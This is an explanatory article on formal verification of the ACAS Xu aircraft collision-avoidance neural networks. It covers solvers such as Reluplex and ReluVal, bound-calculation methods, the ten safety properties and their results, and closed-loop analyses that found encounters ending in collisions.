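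Reluplex found this answer without splitting any ReLU into separate on and off cases. A general-purpose solver would typically treat each ReLU as a choice between the two cases and might have to check every combination.

Repairs can also undo one another repeatedly. In the third row of the table, Reluplex could have restored the ReLU condition by lowering f₁ to 0 again, but that would have broken y = f₁ + f₂. The algorithm therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU. When a ReLU's count reaches five, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment, the algorithm splits the problem in two. One branch assumes that b is at least 0, so f = b, and the other assumes that b is at most 0, so f = 0. Each branch has one fewer ReLU to handle. If one branch leads to a contradiction, Reluplex goes back and tries the other.

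### Ruling an output out

To prove that a forbidden output is impossible, Reluplex also has to show that no further adjustment could succeed. It does this partly by tightening bounds, which means using the equations to narrow the range of each variable. Suppose x can be anywhere between −1 and 1, and outputs of 1.5 or more are forbidden. The steps are:

1. Since b₂ = −x is at most 1, f₂ is at most 1.
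2. Any forbidden output then needs f₁ = y − f₂ ≥ 0.5, so the first ReLU must be on.
3. With that ReLU on, x = b₁ = f₁ ≥ 0.5, which makes b₂ at most −0.5. The second ReLU is therefore off and f₂ = 0.
4. That leaves y = f₁ = x ≤ 1, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5.

The contradiction proves, without any splitting, that none of the infinitely many inputs in the region gives a forbidden output. In larger networks, tightening and splitting make each other more effective. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that once Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, tightening often settled all the rest. Splitting on 30 ReLUs can still give about a billion cases, but that is far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible when splitting on all 300.

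Reluplex can also skip cases by identifying which split led to a contradiction. If it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it can undo the sixth, seventh and eighth without trying their other branches.

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on eight simple questions about two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit for each question. CVC4 and Z3 answered none, and Yices and MathSat answered two each. Gurobi answered three in about a second each but ran out of time whenever it had to split into cases. Reluplex answered all eight in 2 to 93 seconds. However, each question was whether a network could produce a certain output, and in all eight cases it could, so the comparison tested how well the solvers find examples, not how well they prove that none exists.

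Reluplex is sound, meaning that any answer it gives is true, and complete, meaning that it always reaches an answer given enough time. Katz and colleagues prove soundness by considering each kind of step. Pivots rearrange the equations without changing their solutions, tightening removes only values that no solution contains, and splitting keeps every solution in at least one branch. If every branch ends in a contradiction, there is therefore no solution. Reluplex is complete because, in the worst case, it can split on all n ReLUs and solve up to 2ⁿ linear problems, each of which the simplex method can finish. This may take too long to be practical, and both proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas the program rounds its numbers.

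### Calculating bounds on the output

Another approach starts at the input and calculates a range that must contain every possible output. If no forbidden output lies within that range, the property holds.

The simplest version is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. For the small network with x between −1 and 1, the weighted sums b₁ and b₂ both lie in [−1, 1]. After the ReLUs, f₁ and f₂ both lie in [0, 1], so the output lies in [0, 2]. The true range is [0, 1], because an output of 2 would need x to be 1 for the first ReLU and −1 for the second. Interval arithmetic includes such impossible outputs because it ignores that both ReLUs depend on the same x, which is called the dependency problem.

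Interval arithmetic is sound because even an interval that is too wide contains every output the network can produce. But it is incomplete on its own, since it cannot determine whether an output of 1.5, which lies inside [0, 2], is possible.

Splitting the input range can tighten the bounds on the output. When x is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU is off, so the output lies in [0, 1]. When x is between −1 and 0, the first ReLU is off, and the output again lies in [0, 1]. The true output range is therefore [0, 1], so an output of 1.5 is impossible.

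In *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) tested a verifier called ReluVal on the ACAS Xu networks. These networks are a research prototype, although the paper's introduction describes ACAS Xu as already using neural networks. ReluVal calculates bounds on the network's output for each piece of the input region. If the bounds don't show whether the property holds for a piece, ReluVal checks whether one point in it, by default the middle, is a counterexample. If it isn't, ReluVal halves the piece and repeats the process on both halves.

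ReluVal also reduces the dependency problem by keeping formulas instead of numbers for as long as it can. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that calculates a steering angle from a distance d between 4 and 6 and an approach angle t between 1 and 5. Its two hidden nodes compute 2d + 3t and d + t, and the output is the first minus the second. The angle must not exceed 20. Plain intervals give

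[11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22]

which leaves the question open. Both sums are always positive, so the ReLUs are on and ReluVal can subtract the formulas themselves. The output is d + 2t, which lies in [6, 16], and the property holds.

When a ReLU could be either on or off, ReluVal has to replace at least part of the formula with a number, which loses some of the connection to the input. Both ReLUs in the absolute-value network could be on or off, so the range is still [0, 2] until ReluVal splits the input. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes ReluVal as combining symbolic reachability analysis with a search that refines the intervals.

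Two further techniques reduce the number of splits. ReluVal uses gradients to choose the input whose range has the most influence on the output, and halves that range first. Where an output can only rise or only fall as an input increases, ReluVal checks just the two ends of that input's range. Compared with plain intervals, using formulas cut the running time by more than 99.9% in tests by Wang and colleagues, choosing influential inputs cut it by up to 96%, and checking only the ends cut it by about 17%.

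Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal was on average 200 times as fast as Reluplex. The speedup ranged from about 5% on one property to more than 24,000-fold on another. Some of the speedup may come from hardware, because ReluVal can check separate pieces on several processor cores at once.

Splitting input ranges suits ACAS Xu because each network has only five inputs. Halving every range halves the limit on the error that interval arithmetic can introduce, but it also turns one piece into 32. For a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit, halving every range would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces, a number with 237 digits. Carefully choosing which inputs to split helps, but does not solve the problem in general.

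Splitting the inputs into smaller pieces brings the calculated output range as close as desired to the true one, but the two may never match exactly. The splitting may therefore go on forever if the largest output a network can produce is exactly the largest that a property allows. Splitting on ReLUs always ends, because the network has a finite number of them.

### Replacing a ReLU with straight lines

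Linear relaxation keeps more of the connection between input and output than plain intervals do, without splitting. It is easiest to explain from the on-off switch that a solver such as Gurobi uses. Suppose that the input b of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, and that z is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. Its output f then satisfies

b ≤ f ≤ b − l(1 − z) and 0 ≤ f ≤ u·z.

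With z = 1 these inequalities force f to equal b, and with z = 0 they force f to be 0. The difficulty comes from requiring z to be a whole number. Linear relaxation drops that requirement and lets z take any value from 0 to 1. The possible pairs of b and f then fill a triangle:

f ≥ 0,  f ≥ b,  f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l)

The triangle contains some pairs that the real ReLU cannot produce, but it also contains every pair that the ReLU can produce, so the method is still sound. Its sides are straight, so a linear program can handle it.

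In the small network, l = −1 and u = 1 for both ReLUs. The upper sides of the triangles give

f₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and f₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2.

Adding the two cancels x and leaves y ≤ 1. Linear relaxation has found the true upper limit without splitting, whereas plain intervals gave a limit of 2.

The relaxation isn't always this precise. At x = 0, the triangles allow any output from 0 to 1, although the network outputs 0. In a deeper network, the next layer takes this extra range as its input and may widen it further. Wang and colleagues object that methods that rely on relaxation alone raise many false alarms, unless developers train the network to suit these methods.

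### Branch and bound

The usual answer to that objection is to combine relaxation with splitting, an approach called branch and bound. The verifier calculates bounds on the output, and if they are inconclusive, it divides the problem into branches and calculates tighter bounds for each. It drops a branch once the bounds exclude every forbidden output, and stops if it finds a counterexample. ReluVal calculates the bounds using intervals and branches by splitting the input ranges. Other verifiers use linear relaxation, or branch on whether a ReLU is on or off.

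Better bounds reduce the number of branches but take longer to calculate, so the fastest method depends on the network and the property. When outputs of 1.5 or more are forbidden, checking the small network takes two branches with plain intervals but only one with linear relaxation. Reluplex also needs only one, because it works backwards from the forbidden outputs as well as forwards from the input.

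Later tools combine these ideas. Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex with its own linear programming engine, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), which describes the current version. It also handles other functions made of straight pieces, such as the maximum of several values. Its use of formulas for the bounds is similar to ReluVal's. If a question takes too long, Marabou can divide the input region and give each part to a different processor.

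*Marabou 2.0* names nnenum and α,β-CROWN among other verifiers. nnenum follows whole sets of inputs through the network and cuts a set in two where a ReLU switches. In the small network, the first ReLU switches at 0, so nnenum cuts the range [−1, 1] there. The second ReLU does not switch inside either half, so nnenum needs to consider only two of the four combinations of on and off. nnenum also uses quick approximate bounds to avoid cuts that make no difference to the answer.

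α,β-CROWN replaces each undecided ReLU with one straight line above it and one below, which is cheaper than solving a linear program for the full triangle. The line below can be f ≥ αb for any α between 0 and 1, and the tool adjusts α to get the best bound. In the small network, the two lower lines give

y ≥ α₁x − α₂x = (α₁ − α₂)x.

With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, the lowest possible output appears to be −1. When α₁ and α₂ are equal, the bound rises to 0, which is the true minimum.

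The β in the name refers to numbers that bring each branch's condition into the bound. In the branch where the first ReLU is on, f₁ = x, and if α₂ is 0, the lower bound is y ≥ x. Over the whole range [−1, 1], the minimum of this bound is −1, although x cannot be negative in this branch. Because x is at least 0 there, subtracting βx for any positive β cannot raise the right-hand side, so y ≥ x − βx is also true. With β = 1, the bound becomes y ≥ 0. In this example, the tool could instead have restricted x to [0, 1]. In a deep network, however, a branch usually fixes the state of a ReLU in a middle layer, and no simple range of inputs corresponds to that condition. α,β-CROWN tunes α and β by following gradients, much as training tunes weights, and it can calculate bounds for many branches at once on a graphics processor.

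## What did verification find in the ACAS Xu networks?

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of the 45 prototype networks, some on nearly all of them and some on only one. They label each network with two numbers, the first for the previous advisory (COC, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right) and the second for τ, the time until loss of vertical separation (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 seconds). For example, N2,9 is the network for a previous advisory of weak left and a τ of 100 seconds.

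### The ten properties and their results

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, COC scores at most 1,500 | all 45 | proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 |
| 2. In the same situation, COC does not have the worst score | the 36 with a turn as previous advisory | proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23 |
| 3. If the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is not COC | 42 | proved on 42 | 8 |
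| 4. If the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying away more slowly than the ownship, the advisory is not COC | 42 | proved on 42 | 3 |
| 5. If the intruder is very close and approaching from the left, the advisory is strong right | N1,1 | proved | 5 |
| 6. If the intruder is far enough away, the advisory is COC | N1,1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | N1,9 | timed out | – |
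| 8. With large vertical separation and a previous weak left, the advisory is COC or weak left | N2,9 | violated | 11 |
| 9. If an intruder is nearby, the advisory is strong left even after a weak right | N3,3 | proved | 28 |
| 10. If the intruder is far away, the advisory is COC | N4,5 | proved | 6 |

The hours exclude the runs that timed out. The 171 checks produced 130 proofs, 36 violations and 5 time-outs. Properties 1, 3 and 4 account for 125 of the proofs.

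The formal versions replace words such as "distant" with numbers, in feet, radians and feet per second. Property 2 covers every input with

ρ ≥ 55,947.691,  v_own ≥ 1,145,  v_int ≤ 60

and requires the score of COC to be lower than the highest of the five. Property 8 covers

0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760,  −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π,  −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1,  600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200,  600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200

and requires the lowest score to belong to COC or weak left.

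The networks take rescaled inputs, so verifiers check a converted version of each property. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) points out that this leaves a gap between the property an expert writes and the one a tool checks. The platform closes the gap by including the conversion in the formal statement. The verifier PyRAT gave the same results when it checked the properties in this form, so faulty conversion is unlikely to explain the violations.

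### Was property 2 a bad property?

Katz and colleagues checked property 2 on 36 networks and found 35 violations. They accepted these violations because the networks are biased towards repeating the previous advisory, which was a turn in all 36 cases.

This explains why COC is not the best advisory, but the property only requires that it not be the worst. If the previous advisory was weak left, a preference for repeating it would lower the score of weak left, but would not explain why weak right, strong left and strong right also score better than COC.

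A better defence is that the property's region includes some real conflicts. The property limits distance and speed but not direction, so the slow intruder may be straight ahead. An ownship flying at 1,145 feet per second or more would then reach it in about 44 to 56 seconds. At this distance, the original table's penalty for ending a turn too early would also apply to nearly stationary intruders within about four degrees of straight ahead, so ranking COC last there could be correct.

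Katz and colleagues do not report where in the region the violations lie, so it is unclear from their paper whether this defence applies to all of them. Looking up the same states in the original table would help. If the table also ranks COC last, the property is wrong, and if it doesn't, the network approximates the table poorly at those states. The property does seem badly specified, since it treats an intruder behind the aircraft the same as one directly in its path, but some of the 35 networks could still be wrong.

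### The violation of property 8

Reluplex found an input to N2,9 that breaks property 8. Katz and colleagues do not give its coordinates, but it must lie in the region given above. The intruder is behind the ownship, within 45 degrees to the right of directly behind, and is flying in nearly the same direction. The aircraft will not lose vertical separation for 100 seconds, and the ownship's previous advisory was a gentle left turn.

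At this input the network advises weak right, strong left or strong right, but the paper does not specify which. Strong left would double the rate of turn. Either right turn would reverse the manoeuvre and turn the ownship towards the intruder's side. With 100 seconds left before vertical separation is lost, one such advisory is unlikely to cause a collision, and a new one follows a second later. But the previous advisory determines which of the 45 networks is used, so the wrong advisory would switch the system to a different network, whose tendency to repeat the previous advisory could prolong the mistake.

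This violation is a clearer error than those of property 2, because the network's output also differed from the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, so Reluplex confirmed a known fault. Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining the network.

### What later tools added

Property 7 is the only one of the ten that covers a network's whole input range, which helps to explain why Reluplex ran out of time on it. The property is false for N1,9. *UR4NNV* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared several verifiers on the ACAS Xu networks. Marabou found a violation in 81 minutes, and NNV, which computes the exact set of possible outputs, found one in under four hours. N1,9 therefore advises a strong turn for at least one input where the aircraft have 100 seconds before they lose vertical separation and the previous advisory was COC. The comparison does not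 give that input, so it is impossible to say how unusual the encounter is.

Both tools also confirmed the violation of property 8, and Marabou reproduced the 2017 result for property 2, with 35 networks violating it and one satisfying it. Liang and colleagues' tool checks randomly chosen parts of the output set for forbidden outputs. It found a violation of property 8 in about six seconds on average, but found none of property 7 within its one-minute limit. Three faster tools that only calculate outer bounds on the output settled none of the 44 cases in the comparison.

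Verification of property 1 timed out on four networks. The comparison concentrates on cases where a property fails, and property 1 is not among them. Its absence suggests, but does not prove, that the property holds on these four networks too.

The comparison also lists three violations each for properties 3 and 4. Katz and colleagues had proved both properties on 42 networks and left out N1,7, N1,8 and N1,9, so these must be the three that fail. These networks handle encounters in which the previous advisory was COC and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (τ) is at least 60 seconds. An intruder straight ahead but well above or below doesn't call for a turn, so COC is a reasonable advisory. The networks violate the properties only because the formula leaves out τ, which is presumably why the 2017 study excluded them. Even so, the benchmark in *The 7th International Verification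 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks, with 186 cases in total. Its violation count therefore includes some that are not faults.

### Small changes to the input

The ten properties describe particular kinds of encounter. Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness, which means that the advisory at a point stays the same when no input changes by more than δ. They tested one network at five arbitrary points, with five values of δ from 0.01 to 0.1.

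At three of the five points, Reluplex proved that the advisory stayed the same even for δ = 0.1. At each of the other two, it proved this for δ = 0.025 but found an input with a different advisory for δ = 0.05. Proofs took far longer for larger regions. At one point, the time rose from 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 to about four hours for δ = 0.1.

These results don't by themselves show any errors. δ probably refers to the rescaled inputs. If so, a change of 0.05 is about 3,000 feet in distance and 18 degrees in direction, and the correct advisory may well differ over that range. Katz and colleagues accept that a suitable δ has to be chosen separately for each point.

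They also define a global version, which compares two copies of the network on any two inputs within δ of each other and requires each score to differ by at most ε. This version doesn't require choosing specific points, and it allows the advisory to change at a boundary as long as the scores change gradually. But checking it involves twice as many ReLUs and the whole input range, and they could prove it only for small networks.

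Gopinath and colleagues applied DeepSafe, their clustering method, to one ACAS Xu network, using 2,662,704 inputs whose correct advisory was known. These formed 7,100 clusters of more than one input. In the first round they checked the 40 densest clusters, spending up to 12 hours on each. In 18 clusters, Reluplex proved that the network never gives a wrong advisory. In nine others, it ruled out some wrong advisories but timed out on the rest.

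Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, report a larger total of 177 safe regions. In 125 of them, the proof excludes every wrong advisory, and in the other 52 it excludes particular ones. One guarantee, in rescaled inputs, is

|x − (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33)| ≤ 0.28  ⟹  advisory(x) = COC

where the vertical bars add up the differences in all five inputs. If each input is scaled by its full range, the distance alone could change by about 17,000 feet. If all five inputs change equally, each can change by only 5.6% of its range, or about 3,400 feet for the distance. Under the same assumption, this region takes up less than 0.05% of the network's input space, and 125 regions of that size would cover less than 6% of it even if they did not overlap.

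The proofs also cover less space than the clusters. Gopinath and colleagues formed round clusters using straight-line distance, but Reluplex can handle only distance measured as the sum of the absolute differences in each input. With five inputs, the region Reluplex checks has about 5% of the volume of a round region with the same radius.

In six of the first 40 clusters, Reluplex found inputs with a different advisory. The networks' developers said that such an input was likely to be a genuine error only if it had the same heading and speeds as nearby inputs with correct advisories. Four of the six clusters contained errors of this kind. In some, the network advised strong left instead of strong right, and in others strong right instead of COC. The experts confirmed that the errors were valid but called them small-range or border cases, too minor to be of much interest. That may be fair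 where the aircraft are so close that no advisory helps, but turning left instead of right is not in itself a small mistake. The experts also looked only at single inputs and did not simulate what would happen next.

### How much of a region violates a property?

A verifier reports the same result whether one input in a billion violates a property or half of them do. UR4NNV adds a confidence level when it finds no violation, but the number is hard to use. Liang and colleagues report about 40% confidence in both property 6 on N1,1, which Reluplex had proved, and property 7 on N1,9, which Marabou had shown to be false.

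Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, instead calculate guaranteed limits on how likely a violation is. They assume that each input follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the inputs vary independently, the probability that they fall in a box with sides from aᵢ to bᵢ is

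P(box) = Π ½ [erf((bᵢ − μᵢ)/(√2·σᵢ)) − erf((aᵢ − μᵢ)/(√2·σᵢ))]

where erf is a standard function and Π multiplies the five results. The method starts with one box that contains nearly all the probability. It samples points in the box, concentrates on those whose outputs are close to breaking the property, and uses them to decide where to cut. A verifier then classifies each piece as entirely safe, entirely unsafe or undecided, and the method cuts up the most probable undecided piece next. The probabilities of the unsafe pieces add up to a lower limit on the chance of a violation. Adding the undecided pieces gives an upper limit.

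Li and colleagues tested property 2 on nine networks:

| Network | Probability of violation: at least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| N1,6 | 0% | 1.5% |
| N2,2 | 0.8% | 7.6% |
| N2,9 | 0.006% | 4.6% |
| N3,1 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| N3,6 | 1.8% | 8.5% |
| N3,7 | 0.01% | 7.6% |
| N4,1 | 0.005% | 3.8% |
| N4,7 | 2.1% | 8.7% |
| N5,3 | 0% | 2.7% |

Li and colleagues describe property 2 as forbidding COC from having the lowest score, whereas the 2017 version forbids it from having the highest. Under their wording, it would be unsafe to advise COC when the intruder is distant and slow. The figures would then mean that N1,6 advises COC in at most 1.5% of such cases, even though its previous advisory was COC. That is hard to believe of a network trained on a table that mostly gives COC at long range, so the calculation probably used the 2017 version.

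On that reading, violations in N3,1 and N4,7 are common enough that a thousand random inputs from the same distribution should produce at least 20, so finding them doesn't require a proof. In N2,9 they may be as rare as one in 17,000, and random testing could easily miss them. The bell curves were chosen for the test and don't describe how often aircraft meet in a given way, so none of these percentages is a failure rate in flight.

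### What the ten properties leave open

Katz and colleagues do not say who wrote the ten properties. They do not derive them from a certification requirement or claim that they are complete. Julian and Kochenderfer, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to develop the networks, so the properties probably reflect expert knowledge. The stated aims were to rule out needless turns, inconsistent advice within a region, and strong turns when τ is large. Some of the limits look chosen for convenience. For example, 55,947.691 feet has no obvious meaning in aviation and is probably a round number on the rescaled axis.

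Most of the properties cover a tiny share of a network's input space, calculated by multiplying together the fractions of each input's range that the property allows. The share is about 0.02% for properties 1 and 2, 0.05% for property 6, 0.1% for property 8 and one part in 40 million for property 3. Property 4's region has no volume because it fixes the intruder's relative heading at exactly zero. Property 7, which is false, is the only one that covers the whole input space.

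Volume is a crude measure, since a small region may contain the most dangerous encounters. But some of these regions cover moments too late in an encounter to matter much. In property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time a strong turn would move the ownship about 22 feet sideways. Property 5 concerns an intruder 250 to 400 feet away with vertical separation lost, which already counts as a near mid-air collision. Proving that the network gives the right advisory there shows that it behaves sensibly, but the advisory comes too late to help the aircraft. There is more time in property 4, at least three seconds, and in property 9, at least six.

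The properties barely cover crossing traffic. Properties 3 to 6 and 8 to 10 all concern intruders flying in nearly the same direction as the ownship or nearly the opposite direction. For an intruder crossing from the side at 10,000 feet, only property 7 applies, and only to N1,9.

For 40 of the 45 networks, the list includes only properties 1 to 4, and a useless network could satisfy all four. For example, a network could give strong left a score of 0, COC a score of 1 and the other advisories a score of 2, whatever its inputs. All four properties would hold because COC's score would always be below 1,500 and never the worst or the best, but the network would always advise strong left and the aircraft would fly in circles. The real networks are far better than this, but 35 of them fail property 2.

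The properties also apply to the network's raw scores for a single, exactly known state, before ACAS Xu adds its online costs and weighs several possible states. The advisory an aircraft receives may therefore differ from the one a verifier checked.

Requiring the network to agree with the lookup table at every grid point would be much stricter than requiring the ten properties. A network could satisfy all ten and still show nearly all the disagreements that Boniol and colleagues found in states that call for a turn, because so few of those states fall in the regions the properties cover.

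## Do the ACAS Xu networks keep aircraft apart?

Checking one advisory at a time cannot show whether two aircraft will stay apart. Each advisory changes the ownship's path, and so the distance and angles that the next network receives. It also determines which of the 45 networks runs next. The system issues one of five advisories each second, so a one-minute encounter involves about 60 advisories and allows about 10⁴² sequences.

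Advisories that each satisfy a property can still form a dangerous sequence. Suppose a network alternates every second between strong left and strong right when an intruder is close and straight ahead. This satisfies the property that forbids COC in that situation, but the turns cancel out and the aircraft flies almost straight on. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call properties of this kind "only sanity checks".

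### Adding the motion of the aircraft

Most closed-loop studies of these networks treat both aircraft as points that move at constant speed in a horizontal plane. For an aircraft at position (x, y) with speed v, heading φ and turn rate u,

dx/dt = v cos φ,  dy/dt = v sin φ,  dφ/dt = u

The advisory sets the ownship's turn rate, which is positive to the left, negative to the right and 0 for COC. With angles in radians, one second of turning moves the aircraft to

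x′ = x + (v/u)(sin(φ + u) − sin φ)

y′ = y + (v/u)(cos φ − cos(φ + u))

and its new heading is φ + u. The new positions give the next inputs for the network:

ρ = √((x_int − x_own)² + (y_int − y_own)²)

θ = direction from ownship to intruder − φ_own

ψ = φ_int − φ_own

An aircraft in a steady turn flies a circle of radius v/u, where v is its speed and u is its turn rate. A weak turn has a radius of about 4,400 feet at 114 feet per second and about 42,000 feet at 1,100 feet per second. The same advisory therefore has very different effects on slow and fast aircraft.

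### Following encounters forwards

Julian and Kochenderfer started where encounters begin and followed them forwards. They studied HorizontalCAS, an open-source system they had modelled on an early version of ACAS Xu. They divided all possible encounters into small boxes, called cells, and repeated three steps for each second of flight:

1. For every cell the aircraft might be in, the verifier ReluVal finds all the advisories that the network gives anywhere in that cell.
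2. For each of those advisories, the motion equations give limits on where the aircraft could be one second later.
3. Every cell that overlaps those limits joins the set of reachable cells for the next second.

This method, called forward reachability, stops without a proof if a near mid-air collision enters the reachable set. If the set stops changing and contains no collision, none can occur however long the encounter lasts. The method is sound because it assumes that the network may give any of a cell's advisories at any point in the cell, so the reachable set includes every real encounter. The set also includes some impossible encounters, so a collision in it may not be real.

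HorizontalCAS is easier to analyse than ACAS Xu because its 40 networks have layers of 25 nodes, half the usual number, and the ownship always flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. The analysis still needed 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries to ReluVal and 227 hours of processor time. It proved that the aircraft are at least 1,046 feet apart at every whole second. The method doesn't check the distance between those times, but at these speeds the aircraft can come at most about 190 feet closer, so the margin is ample.

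The proof assumes that the intruder flies perfectly straight and that the ownship does too when the advisory is COC. It failed when the turn rates were allowed to differ slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the penalty for an alert and retrained the networks. The new networks alerted more often, and the proof now held with turn-rate errors of 0.2 degrees per second.

They could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed. They note that an intruder that can manoeuvre as well as the ownship can chase it into a collision. They also could not prove safety with position errors of up to 5%, because many cells then allowed both strong left and strong right turns, and the method could not rule out endless reversals. A companion system that advises climbs and descents had a similar problem when pilots responded three seconds late. Adding a rule against a second reversal made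 that system provably safe.

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, applied forward reachability to the ACAS Xu prototype, using the five networks for aircraft at the same altitude. They fixed the speeds at 700 feet per second for the ownship and 600 for the intruder, and assumed that the ownship first detects the intruder at 8,000 feet. Their method covers every moment of the flight, including the time between advisories. They divided the starting positions and headings into 198,764 boxes and split any box they could not prove safe into smaller ones.

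Twelve days of computing proved safety for 90.3% of the possible starts. The proven share was about 75% where the intruder approached from ahead on the left or right, and 85% to 100% elsewhere. The other 9.7% are unproven, and some or all of them may be safe.

In *Neural network verification methods for closed-loop ACAS Xu properties*, Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2021) also used the verifiers NNV and nnenum to analyse the prototype in selected scenarios. Bak and Tran, who took part in that study, later noted that such work had covered only small sets of starting states.

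### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran set out to cover the prototype's whole operating range, with ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, intruder speeds from 0 to 1,200, and every direction and heading. They assume perfect sensors, immediate compliance and an intruder that flies straight, all of which favour the system. They also assume that both aircraft keep a constant speed. Either the aircraft are at the same altitude throughout, or τ falls by one each second until they lose vertical separation.

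Bak and Tran made the problem finite by rounding. Before the network runs, the computer rounds the relative position to a grid of 500-foot squares, each speed to a step of 100 feet per second, and the ownship's heading to a step of 1.5 degrees. All encounters that round to the same values get the same advisory, so a verifier can find that advisory by running the network, without analysing its ReLUs.

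The search starts from collisions because they occupy a small part of the space. Only relative positions matter, so Bak and Tran placed the intruder at the origin, flying east, and put the ownship anywhere within 500 feet of it. This gave

There are 1,267,200 cases, one for each combination of 4 squares, 11 ownship speeds, 12 intruder speeds, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 kinds of vertical motion.

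Suppose the last advisory in one of these cases was weak right. The algorithm runs the motion equations backwards for one second to find where the aircraft must have been. This step is exact, because for a fixed turn rate the equations are linear when written in terms of the velocities vx and vy:

dvx/dt = −u·vy,  dvy/dt = u·vx

The algorithm then runs the networks on every rounded state in that earlier region and keeps only those where the advisory is weak right. It repeats this from the states it kept, second by second. If no states remain, nothing can lead to that collision. If a remaining state is more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where ACAS Xu is not yet active, the algorithm has found a complete path from a valid start to a collision.

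Bak and Tran prove two theorems about this search. The soundness theorem guarantees that the rounded system is safe if the search finds no path to a collision in any case. This holds because any such path would pass through a rounded state at each second, and the search would have kept all of those states. The theorem does not cover the original networks, which receive unrounded inputs and may give different advisories.

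It also covers only whole seconds. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each can cross the 1,000-foot collision circle in 0.42 seconds, between two checks. Bak and Tran say their method could be extended to continuous time by enlarging the sets it checks. At the highest speeds, this would mean showing that the aircraft are never within about 1,700 feet of each other at any whole second.

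If the search finds a path, the computer picks a starting point from it and replays the encounter with the original, unrounded networks. If the aircraft stay apart, it halves one of the rounding steps and searches again. According to the completeness theorem, this process ends either with a proof for a rounded system or with a collision in the original one.

For the main case, the proof assumes that every starting state in a ball around some collision path leads to the same sequence of advisories. Each second of motion can be reversed exactly, so the ball leads to a region of collisions with nonzero volume, and a fine enough grid has a case that fits inside that region. If a collision occurs only at isolated points, the proof relies on the limited precision of computer numbers, and Bak and Tran accept that this part is less practical. Finding a collision is the stronger result, because the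 collision is real for the original networks, whereas a proof of safety applies only to a rounded version.

### Four collisions

The search soon found paths to a collision, and replaying the starts on the original networks also produced collisions. Bak and Tran print four encounters second by second:

| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Distance at first turn advisory | Distance at collision | Distance if the ownship had flown straight |
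|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 59,661 ft | 309 ft | about 490 ft |
| 114 | 1,100 | 54,540 ft | 253.5 ft | about 4,260 ft |
| 964 | 1,198 | 53,264 ft | 498.5 ft | about 56,000 ft |
| 111 | 390 | 35,436 ft | 471 ft | about 75 ft |

The last column is calculated from the starting positions and speeds that Bak and Tran give, and does not appear in their paper. It shows the closest approach, except in the third encounter, where it shows the distance at the moment the aircraft lose vertical separation. The first and last encounters would have been near mid-air collisions even without the system, which failed to prevent them. In the other two, the system caused the near mid-air collision.

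The second encounter is a tail chase. The intruder starts 61,462 feet away, almost directly behind the ownship and slightly to its left. Its course will take it past the ownship's right side. The ownship is about 2,200 feet to the left of that course and moving slowly away from it.

| Step (one per second) | Advisory | Distance | Direction of intruder | Relative heading of intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
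| 1 | COC | 61,462 ft | 165° | −17° |
| 8 | weak right | 54,540 ft | 166° | −17° |
| 19 | weak right | 43,699 ft | −177° | −1° |
| 30 | weak right | 32,849 ft | −160° | 16° |
| 45 | weak right | 17,846 ft | −136° | 38° |
| 55 | strong right | 7,604 ft | −120° | 53° |
| 59 | weak right | 3,418 ft | −107° | 65° |
| 61 | strong right | 1,299 ft | −101° | 68° |
| 62 | strong right | 253.5 ft | −77° | 71° |

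At step 8, the advisory changes from COC to weak right, which turns the ownship towards the intruder's path. By step 19, the two aircraft are flying almost parallel, with the ownship still about 2,600 feet to one side of that path. The ownship would have been safe if it had stopped turning then. But the right-turn advisories continue for another 43 seconds, and by the end the ownship has turned 88.5 degrees and flown in front of the intruder.

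In the third encounter, the aircraft are at different altitudes and will lose vertical separation after 75 seconds. If both had flown straight, their paths would have crossed long before then. The advisories turn the ownship gradually until it is flying beside the intruder, and it is still there when they lose vertical separation. The final distance violates the limit by only 1.5 feet. Bak and Tran add that ending the right turn a few seconds earlier would apparently have avoided the collision.

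In the first encounter, the system advises a weak right turn as soon as the intruder is in range, which puts the ownship on a wide circle that crosses the intruder's path. The motion equations show that a strong turn in either direction, held from that moment, would have kept the ownship at least 2,500 feet from that path. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might solve the problem, but the existing range left enough time for a strong turn.

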